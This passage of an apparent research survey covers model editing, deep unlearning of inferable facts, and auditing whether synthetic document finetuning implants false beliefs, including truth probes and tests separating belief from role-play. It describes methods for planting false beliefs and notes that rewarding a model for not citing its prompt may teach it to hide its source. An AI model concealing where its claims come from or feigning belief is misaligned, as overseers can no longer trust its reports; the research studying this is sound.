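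Even a model that passed all these tests would have learned only the history of one event. Its knowledge of how engineers dismantle iron structures or what diplomatic agreements can achieve would be unchanged. Some of the stories don't describe a cause of the new fact. When an edit moves the origin of cricket from England to Australia, the trained model's explanation is that researchers discovered colonial documents from the 1790s. That discovery gives people a reason to change their minds about where cricket began, but it doesn't explain what caused anyone to invent the game.

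### Which consequences are the right ones?

An edit that only changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome leaves some consequences undetermined, such as whether the tower was in Paris in 1950. It was if engineers moved it last year, but not if historians had been wrong about its location all along.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect this to the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new. One of their examples is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the claim gives no reason to prefer any of these. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, which people would normally use to evaluate a surprising claim.

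One way to handle the uncertainty is to give each possible world $w$ a probability and average over them. For any other claim $B$,

$$P(B \mid \text{edit}) = \sum_w P(B \mid w)\, P(w \mid \text{edit})$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the tower having moved to Rome recently and 0.3 to its always having stood there. It should then be certain that the tower is in Italy, which is true in either case, but only 70 percent confident that it was in Paris in 1950. A benchmark can fairly use a single correct answer for the tower's current country, but not for its location in 1950. A story like those in CODE removes much of the uncertainty by specifying which case is true, which may be another reason why it helps.

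The correct probabilities for related claims after an edit depend on the probabilities the model assigned before it, so the same edit could justify different conclusions in two models. Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a small transformer on sentences generated from Wikidata and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave an exact probability for every related claim. After editing, the transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these, so the edits spread poorly even though the correct probabilities were known.

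The problem is worse for causal claims. RippleEdits generates its tests from Wikidata using templates and logical rules written for 54 relations, and *ChainEdit* (2025) likewise uses logical rules to carry an edit to related facts. No comparable set of rules exists for how iron rusts. The explanation also applies to every iron object, so there is no single subject whose key an editing method could use. Huang and colleagues' editing method can change what a model writes about a cause, but their tests did not cover what else would be true if the new cause were real.

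Suppose a model is edited so that iron rusts in damp nitrogen. The obvious consequence is that a nail kept in damp nitrogen will rust. But rust is a compound of iron and oxygen, so the edit leaves open whether rust no longer contains oxygen, whether nitrogen can turn into oxygen, or whether "rust" now refers to a different substance. Each answer would change a different part of chemistry. Hase and colleagues make a similar point about a moon made of cheese. Nobody can list the consequences of the most demanding edits, even though those edits would be the best test of an editing method.

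Real revisions to causal knowledge are easier to test. Doctors once blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but later found that a bacterium causes many of them. Antibiotics can therefore cure these ulcers, and reducing stress alone usually won't, though acid can still make an ulcer worse. Current models already encode this newer explanation, so researchers would need either a model trained only on older texts or an invented disease with the same causal structure. They could then edit the cause, without mentioning treatment, and check whether the model recommends a different treatment.

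## Can knowledge be removed when it can be inferred from what remains?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. Developers may want to remove private information, copyrighted material or dangerous knowledge, but retraining a large model without the relevant documents is usually too expensive.

Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Ann is Cal's grandmother. The easiest result to achieve is suppression, in which the model stops giving the answer but retains the fact. For example, it might output "I don't know" when asked who Cal's grandmother is but still pick Ann from a list. After deletion, the weights no longer supply the fact, however the question is worded. Losing memorized text, as OLMo did after the curvature edit, is not enough for deletion, because a model can lose the wording of a passage and still retain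 the facts in it.

Even deleting the fact that Ann is Cal's grandmother achieves little if the model still stores the facts that Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Cal's mother. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can infer the deleted one. The model can infer it too, at least if it writes out its steps, so a wrong immediate answer doesn't show that the fact can't be recovered.

### Blocking every route

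To make the fact impossible to infer, the developer has to delete it and at least one fact from every set that it can be inferred from. Here the only such set contains two facts, so it is enough to delete the original fact and either of those two.

Now suppose the model stores the facts that Dee is Cal's sister, that Bea is Dee's mother and that Ann is Dee's grandmother. If siblings in this family share both parents, Ann must be Cal's grandmother too. Deleting one fact from each route to this conclusion may not be enough, because someone may be able to infer a deleted fact from the others. For example, if we delete "Ann is Bea's mother" and "Dee is Cal's sister", the model still stores the fact that Bea is the mother of both children. They must then be siblings, so Dee's grandmother is also Cal's.

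Three deletions are enough if the developer chooses them well. Besides the target, they can delete "Ann is Bea's mother" and "Ann is Dee's grandmother", which leaves nothing connecting Ann to the family. Or they can delete "Bea is Cal's mother" and "Dee is Cal's sister", which cuts Cal off instead. If Cal has $n$ sisters, the developer must delete at least $n + 2$ facts: the target, one from the route through Bea and one from the route through each sister, since these routes have no facts in common. They must delete more if the model stores the reverse of each fact separately, such as "Bea is Ann's daughter".

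Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this stronger goal deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts a model has, $R$ a set of rules, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from them. Deleting a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns a fact $f$ if

$$f \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

The set $U$ is minimal if leaving any one of its facts in place would make $f$ deducible again. A fact can have several minimal sets, such as the one that cuts off Ann and the one that cuts off Cal. Finding the best one can be computationally very hard.

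### Removing one family fact

Wu and colleagues invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, such as that a husband's child is also his wife's. Deeply unlearning a fact means removing it so that it can't be inferred from what remains, which could require more than ten deletions for a single fact. For more than half of the relationships, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete.

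The researchers trained four language models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using four methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the target fact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the fact less likely, but relative to the original model, which limits the damage. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the fact, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts the model's word probabilities instead of its weights.

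Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, taking whichever set it came closest to removing completely:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

The table shows what percentage of the other facts survived once recall had reached at least 80 percent.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
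| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage to other facts. But to reach 80 percent recall, every method lost more than a fifth of the other facts. Most of the damage was close to the target. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships.

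These figures may overstate the methods' success, because removing a minimal set blocks the deduction only if every fact in the set is gone. A method that removes eight of its ten facts can leave the target deducible, unless it also happens to block the remaining ways of deducing it. However, the methods trained only on the target and had no information about which supporting facts to remove. The experiment shows that removing a fact doesn't automatically remove enough of the facts that imply it, much as editing a fact doesn't automatically update its consequences.

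### Inferences that are only likely

Outside a family tree, few conclusions follow from strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of removing from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model may still contain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Most people would infer from these that Mount Fuji is a volcano, although the inference isn't certain because meteorites form craters too.

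Wei and colleagues removed 200 encyclopedic facts from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and searched for related facts up to three steps away. To account for possible inferences, they had another language model, o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the removed one. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 removed facts.

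In most of the tests, the measured success of unlearning fell by at least a fifth when related facts were counted, although some of the largest proportional drops started from scores close to zero. One method, which combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts to keep, reduced the judge's score in Qwen by 70 percent when only the target counted and by 53 percent when related facts counted too. The corresponding figures for another method in Llama were 96 and 66 percent, but it also changed the model's answers on 85 percent of the neighbouring facts. Even facts the model was unsure of could help reveal the target.

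Success also depends on the kind of question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms of indirect question about facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. The table gives an invented example of each form, about Cal's family, and shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost after unlearning with task vectors.

| Kind of question | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
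|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Cal's grandmother? | 59 | 61 | 69 |
| Chain | Where was Cal's grandmother born? | 64 | 71 | 77 |
| General rule | Grandmothers may attend Cal's school play. May Ann? | 53 | 71 | 65 |
| Other name | Who is the grandmother of Bea's son? | 40 | 39 | 58 |
| Two conditions | Who is grandmother to both Cal and Dee? | 69 | 66 | 71 |
| Elimination | Which of Cal's grandmothers isn't Eve? | 35 | 26 | 32 |
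| Reversed condition | None of Ann's grandchildren plays chess. Does Cal? | 28 | 41 | 52 |

Testing only direct questions and chains would have overestimated how much these models had forgotten. The kind of question that was hardest to suppress varied by method. With another method, Llama lost 79 percent of its accuracy on elimination questions but only 11 percent on chains. Some of the variation may also come from guessing, since an elimination question can narrow the possible answers.

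### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

If unlearning a fact doesn't also remove the facts that support it, a developer can find those facts first and add them to the list of facts to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Their method, DUMIC, prompts the model for facts related to the target's subject and follows them toward its object. It also uses the Jacobian lens to find related names that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers. In Gemma 4 31B, adding the lens raised the share of targets for which DUMIC found at least one valid route between subject and object from 76 to 93 percent.

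DUMIC then treats each fact as a link between two people or things and looks for the cheapest set of links that separates the subject from the object, known as a minimum cut. In the example with one sister, this means separating Ann from Cal by cutting two links. If $c(t)$ is the cost of deleting fact $t$, the method chooses

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

among all the sets $C$ that break every route it has found. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it, so DUMIC prefers to delete facts the model is less sure of.

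Wang and colleagues removed 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from each of two models. The table shows the results with NPO, in percent. A route counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and partly broken if the model's confidence falls. The unmodified Gemma model scored 81 percent on the reasoning test.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B, routes broken | Qwen3.5 27B, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, routes broken | Gemma 4 31B, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning |
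|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79 | 89 | 57 | 90 | 75 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 97 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 93 | 78 | 70 | 90 | 71 |

The minimum cut broke more routes than removing the targets alone, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. Gemma's score of 100 percent is misleading. That version changed its answers about all the nearby facts and failed every reasoning question, but its score on general exam questions fell only from 76 to 73 percent. It may have lost the ability to answer in the required format, which would score as perfect forgetting on this measure.

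Removing only the targets already broke many routes, perhaps because the targets can be used to infer one another. Wang and colleagues chose the facts with the most routes to them, so many may concern the same central characters. Results also worsened with more targets. In Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 99 percent with 50 targets to 92 percent with 100 and 73 percent with 200. The benchmark *GONE* (2026) also tests chains of two and three facts, along with neighbouring facts that should remain.

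### Lookup or extraction?

After choosing which facts to remove, a developer has to choose which weights to change. In the three-stage account of recall, MLP layers look up a subject's attributes and attention heads later extract the requested one. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* for changing the lookup stage. Disabling the lookup keeps an athlete's sport from entering the residual stream. If only the usual extraction is disabled, "basketball" remains in the athlete's representation, and other heads may still extract it when the question is worded differently.

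Common localization methods may favour the wrong stage because they look for components with a strong effect on the output. Many facts share the same extraction components, which affect the output directly, while lookup is spread across more components. Ranking components by their effect can therefore select those that extract a fact and miss those that look it up.

Guo and colleagues tested this on two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers for athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer and picked the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they measured which MLP layers affected the answer through the extraction components. They then trained each model to give a false answer by finetuning only the lookup layers, and compared this with finetuning either a similar number of weights chosen by causal tracing or the whole model.

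In tests that changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they led the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. Further training recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information after the causal tracing edits, compared with about 20 percent after the lookup edits.

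The advantage was smaller when the edits reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions, but further training restored little of the original knowledge with any method, so those results don't show which method's edits last longest. Most of the experiments replaced a fact with a false one instead of only removing it. A model can also infer an athlete's sport from their team or trophies, and the tests with reworded questions, probes and further training don't check for this.

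Later work supports the value of finding the right weights, but doesn't directly replicate the result about lookup. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew where the details were stored. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. When the researchers used the correct locations, even a simple gradient-based method removed the details thoroughly.

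The weights in this experiment were scattered at random, so it doesn't show that the lookup stage is the best target. It also doesn't show that an ordinary model confines its facts so neatly. Boglioni and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) and by Hase and colleagues as evidence that current localization methods don't identify the weights that make removal succeed.

Precise removal can even make the removed fact easier to infer. A method that removed only "Ann is Cal's grandmother" would leave both facts about mothers intact, whereas a cruder method might damage one of them by accident. Better localization therefore helps only if the developer also chooses the right facts to remove.

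### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge that a developer has removed from a model often returns with further training, which suggests that many removal methods mainly suppress it. The alternative is to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training documents, while a milder version had a classifier review some of them first.

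O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than chance on a test of the unwanted knowledge when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Filtering by topic can succeed where deleting single facts fails because it also removes many of the facts from which the unwanted one could be inferred. A filter that dropped every document about Ann's family would remove the facts about grandmothers, mothers and sisters. One that dropped only the sentences calling Ann a grandmother would leave the other facts, from which a model could still infer that she is one. But the filtered models could still reason with the unwanted information when the prompt supplied it, so they might also use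 any premises that the filter had missed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard useful text. It also reports that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. The models could have learned it from stray passages or inferred it from other facts.

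Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make medical knowledge harder to learn later by combining filtering with suppression during the original training. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent. A model with a billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers as it did with filtering alone. This result covers medical text as a whole and doesn't distinguish drug names from explanations of how drugs work.

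### Names and mechanisms

Almost nothing else in a model would help someone infer a person's driver's licence number, so deleting the number itself may be enough. Boglioni and colleagues included these numbers as an unpredictable kind of detail, along with email addresses, which are easier to predict. Family relationships can be inferred in many more ways, but the facts that support those inferences concern the same few people, and a developer might accept losing them all.

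Mount Fuji is an intermediate case. One premise is that this mountain has a crater at its summit, and the other is about craters in general. Deleting the first blocks the inference with little other harm, while deleting the second would damage the model's knowledge of every volcano. DUMIC might not distinguish between them, because it estimates the harm of deleting a fact from the model's confidence in it. A better measure would count how many answers worth keeping depend on the fact.

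It may be impossible to stop a model from inferring an explanation without also deleting knowledge the developer wants to keep. A model that has lost the statement that iron rusts in the presence of water and oxygen could still infer this from how metals react with oxygen, how water carries charged particles and why paint protects a ship. The same knowledge helps explain batteries, combustion and the choice of materials for a bridge.

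For causal mechanisms, the answer still rests mostly on argument. Experiments have shown that a removed fact can often still be inferred, and that removing its supporting facts can damage other knowledge, but these experiments used family trees, fictional characters and encyclopedic triples. O'Brien and colleagues tested technical knowledge but don't report separate results for names and mechanisms. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, and contrast this with general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A specialized laboratory procedure might fit that description. The chemistry behind rust probably doesn't, but none of these studies trained a model on chemistry without any mention of rusting and then asked it what happens to a wet nail.

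## Can an auditor tell whether a model believes an explanation?

After editing a model or trying to make it unlearn something, a developer may want to check what it now treats as true. A few reworded questions might be enough to check which city it places the Eiffel Tower in. An explanation is harder to check because it applies to cases that never came up in training. A model could repeat that rusting needs water and oxygen, then answer that a nail will rust in oxygen-free water.

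As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it states the claim when asked, uses it in other tasks and sticks to it when challenged. This definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether models have beliefs as people do. Edited models can fail the last condition even when unchallenged, stating the new fact and then denying it.

### What a probe on one sentence can miss

An auditor could also try to read a belief from the model's activations. A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. In a simple version, its direction is the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones:

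$$w = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so $w = (2,0)$. The sentence "Cakes should bake at 450°F" is false, since the usual temperature is about 350°F. Its activation is $(-1,0)$, which gives a score of 0.12. After the model is trained on the false claim, the activation is $(1,0)$ and the score is 0.88.

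The new score doesn't show that the model uses the claim. A related statement such as "An oven that only reaches 400°F is too cool for cakes" has its own activation, which may still score 0.12, and the model may still write code that sets a smart oven to 350°F. The score also doesn't show whether the model would keep the claim if the user objected, because the objection would add text that affects all later activations.

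### Twenty-four false claims

Belief depth is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model learned in its original training. To measure it, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. (The cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends.)

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
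| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The researchers expanded each claim into a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They implanted the claims in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For localized weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which works like MEMIT but restricts the change to directions that should not affect other facts.

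For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model came up with types of documents that could be written as if the claim were true, such as textbooks and news articles. It then wrote and revised 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each. The training data also included 40,000 ordinary web documents, which made the finetuned model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

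Three tests measured generality. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, through the faster wear on hotter ovens.

Three more tests measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the results.

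| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Usually used the claim, except egregious ones | Rarely used it | Usually used the claim, except egregious ones |
| Indirect consequences and estimates | Often used it | Rarely used it | Often used it |
| Told to doubt what it had learned | Large drop | Failed | Slight drop |
| Criticism and debate | Often gave up the claim | Failed | Kept all but the least plausible claims |
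| Standard truth probe | Mostly read as true | Weak effect | Mostly read as true, except the most egregious |
| Adversarial truth probe | Read as false | Read as false | Only the most plausible claims read as true |

AlphaEdit's failure is only partly evidence about localization, because the method needs a short subject and a short object. Slocum and colleagues therefore had to break each description into single statements. The model couldn't connect statements that left out the context, and when a statement included it, the edit attached the new object to a long phrase instead of to the subject. Adding more rewordings of each statement didn't help consistently. An editor that stores triples may be poorly suited to explanations that depend on how several facts combine.

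The SDF results also show why direct questions are a weak test. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied. The model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it became much better at using the claim to answer indirect questions. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have rated a model trained on paraphrases about as highly as one trained on varied documents.

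More reasoning rarely undid the training. The researchers encouraged Qwen3-32B to reason longer and more critically about six of the claims, using up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe, so this persistence could reflect a lack of practice at self-criticism as much as a deep belief.

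### Believing and pretending

A model can use a claim consistently because it is playing a role. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* tested this by prompting Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to believe the false claim that honey spoils. The model scored 100 percent on all four standard measures of belief, two using multiple-choice questions and two using open questions. It still scored close to 100 percent when the prompt added challenges that earlier work had used to test whether a belief was real.

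The same post proposed checking whether the model acts on the claim when doing so conflicts with another goal, such as avoiding harm. If a user plans to drink bleach as a sports drink, a model that is only pretending to believe bleach is safe should stop pretending. The first attempt was inconclusive, possibly because the finetuned model had not learned the claim about bleach well.

Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on their own claims. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence that SDF did more than teach the model to play a role, but it isn't conclusive, because models sometimes give harmful answers even in situations they describe as fictional in their reasoning.

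Another sign of role-play is that the model names the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned where it came from, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The trained model was still more likely than an SDF model to give up a claim when users objected.

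They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that it may only have taught the model to hide its source. A high score on a measure of belief is less trustworthy after a model has been trained to improve that score.

### Why two truth probes disagree

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about which category an entity belongs to, such as whether a name refers to an airline or a plant. They then put implanted claims in multiple-choice questions and applied the probe at the letter of the chosen answer. After SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

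Their adversarial probe was designed to catch implanted falsehoods. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which the model had received no extra training. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. The probe could therefore use any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

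An invented example with two dimensions shows how the two probes can disagree about the same activation.

| Statement | Activation | Standard probe, $w = (1,0)$ | Adversarial probe, $w = (1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | $(1,0)$ | 1 (true) | 1 (true) |
| Ordinary falsehood | $(-1,0)$ | −1 (false) | −1 (false) |
| Implanted truth | $(1,0)$ | 1 (true) | 1 (true) |
| Implanted falsehood | $(1,-1)$ | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |

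Ordinary truths and falsehoods don't differ in the second dimension, so training gave the standard probe no signal to use it. The implanted truths stop the adversarial probe from simply detecting synthetic training. If they also had the activation $(1,-1)$, no probe could separate them from the implanted falsehoods.

In the real experiment, the adversarial probe identified most implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate for the probe as a sign of genuine belief, since a model that treats a claim as false should represent it differently from a truth.

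A probe's low error rate doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine an adversarial probe and found that some of the features it relied on concerned falsehood, such as conspiracy theories. Others concerned hypothetical scenarios, or whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected the style of the documents from which the model learned a claim.

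Neither probe directly tests whether a model believes an explanation. The standard probe was trained on attribute facts, so applying it to a law of physics assumes that the model represents truth the same way for both kinds of claim. It was also less reliable outside the multiple-choice format. In ordinary chat, it often classified the false claims as true even in the unedited model.

### Cakes and gravity

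The claim about cakes resembles an attribute fact, because it mainly changes one value for one kind of thing. The claim about gravity is a law. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. By the working definition, the model used the claim but didn't keep it.

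Laws might fail because they are explanatory, because they are implausible, or because so much else contradicts them. The other claims help separate the first possibility from the other two.

| | Little contradicts it | Much contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute or event | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | New Zealand has a third main island |
| Mechanism or law | Roman concrete absorbs methane | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

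Slocum and colleagues graded the claims about New Zealand, gravity and cakes as egregious, and egregious claims were the fragile group. Most of their subtle claims describe mechanisms, including how Antarctic bedrock would rise if the ice melted and why traders favour certain prices. SDF models generally used and defended these claims, so a claim does not fail just because it is explanatory.

Plausibility explains much more. The researchers measured how much probability the unedited model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. For most tests, this probability accounted for more than half of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked ($r^2$ of nearly 0.6). The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a much weaker predictor.

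A claim may be implausible precisely because other knowledge contradicts it, and the gravity claim has an unusual number of such conflicts. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius $r$, gravity must supply an acceleration of $4\pi^2 r/T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the planet's year. If gravity weakens with distance as $1/r^n$, then

$$\frac{1}{r^n} \propto \frac{r}{T^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2 \propto r^{\,n+1}$$

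Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. An inverse square law gives it a year of $1.52^{1.5}$, or about 1.9 Earth years, which is correct. An inverse cube law gives $1.52^2$, or about 2.3. Changing the strength of gravity can't fix this, because Earth's year already determines that strength. The years of the other planets also conflict with an inverse cube law, and a model's training data covers all of them. A higher baking temperature conflicts with many recipes, but someone could dismiss those as bad advice.

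The 24 claims don't show whether low plausibility or the number of contradictions matters more. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing claims that are unlikely but isolated. For example, the claim that everyone in a small, obscure village wears three hats to weddings is hard to believe, but it contradicts almost nothing else a model has learned. If SDF implanted this claim more deeply than a law that the model initially rated equally probable, the law's contradictions would probably be the reason.

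### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examined whether implanting a claim changes how a model represents related statements. It used SDF to train Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three claims: the one about cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are. For each claim, it tested 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, along with their negations. One statement for the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

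The table shows average truth probe scores before and after training.

| Claim and model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.34 |
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 to 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.38 to 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.68 to 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.26 |
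| Arithmetic, 3B | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.37 |
| Arithmetic, 8B | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.28 |

In the 8B model, the cake claim's score rose sharply while the scores of related statements hardly changed, which a probe on the claim alone would have missed. The arithmetic claim, the most law-like, was the only one that clearly spread to related statements in both models. But it also had twice as many training documents as the cake claim, so the comparison doesn't show that law-like claims spread more easily.

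The scores aren't reliable probabilities. The scores for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but before training the averages added up to between 0.87 and 1.23. The 3B model also gave the false claim about the dwarf planet a score of 0.94 before it was trained on any of the documents. An auditor who measured only the trained model could have mistaken a high score for a successful implant.

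Statements with very low initial scores tended to rise the most. A statement that starts at 0.09 has more room to rise than one that starts at 0.85, and it can still end with a lower score. The larger rise is therefore compatible with the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant.

Training on false claims also affected unrelated knowledge. In the 8B model, the average gap between the scores of simple true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. Sutradhar and Roger also found, with a different test, that SDF models became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

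The effects of training can also fail to spread to a model's wider behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in later tasks. By contrast, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views affected a later task that measured gender bias.

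The difference in content may explain why these results appear to contradict SDF's success in practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues implanted specific facts, such as a temperature that a model can copy into a program. A document about factory farming may change how a model describes the industry without determining what it should do in another task. The conversations also differed from the documents in format and subject, so we can't tell from the study which difference made the views carry over.

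### An audit of one explanation

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model believes that iron rusts only when both water and oxygen reach it. The most likely alternative is that the model has learned only to associate water with rust. If the training data often contained the phrase "water and oxygen", the model would give that answer in either case, so the auditor needs questions that a model with the belief would answer differently from a model with only the association.

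| Test | Question | Needs water and oxygen | Needs only water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | If we boil water to drive out the air and seal a nail in it under oil, will the nail be rusty in a week? | No | Yes |
| Intervention | If we leave a nail in damp air, will it be rusty in a month? | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual | A nail rusted in a damp shed. Would it have rusted if the shed had held damp nitrogen? | No | Yes |
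| Counterfactual | Would the same nail have rusted if the shed had been blue? | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | A sealed crate of iron tools is damp inside. Is it worth adding packets that absorb oxygen? | Yes | No |
| False premise | How fast does a nail rust in water without oxygen? | It barely rusts | Gives a time |

An intervention question asks what will happen if someone changes the conditions. A counterfactual question asks how a past event would have been different if one condition had changed. The questions about damp air and the blue shed don't separate the two beliefs, but they catch a model that answers "no" whenever a question describes an unusual set-up. The boiled water experiment is common in schools, so the model may have memorized its result. The crate is probably better evidence because fewer texts describe it.

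The false premise is a mild challenge. Sutradhar and Roger used a similar one after implanting the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked for the best ferry routes for seeing the city's skyline, so a model that believed the claim had to contradict the question's premise. For a stronger challenge, the auditor should tell the model twice that its answer about the crate is wrong and check whether it changes its answer.

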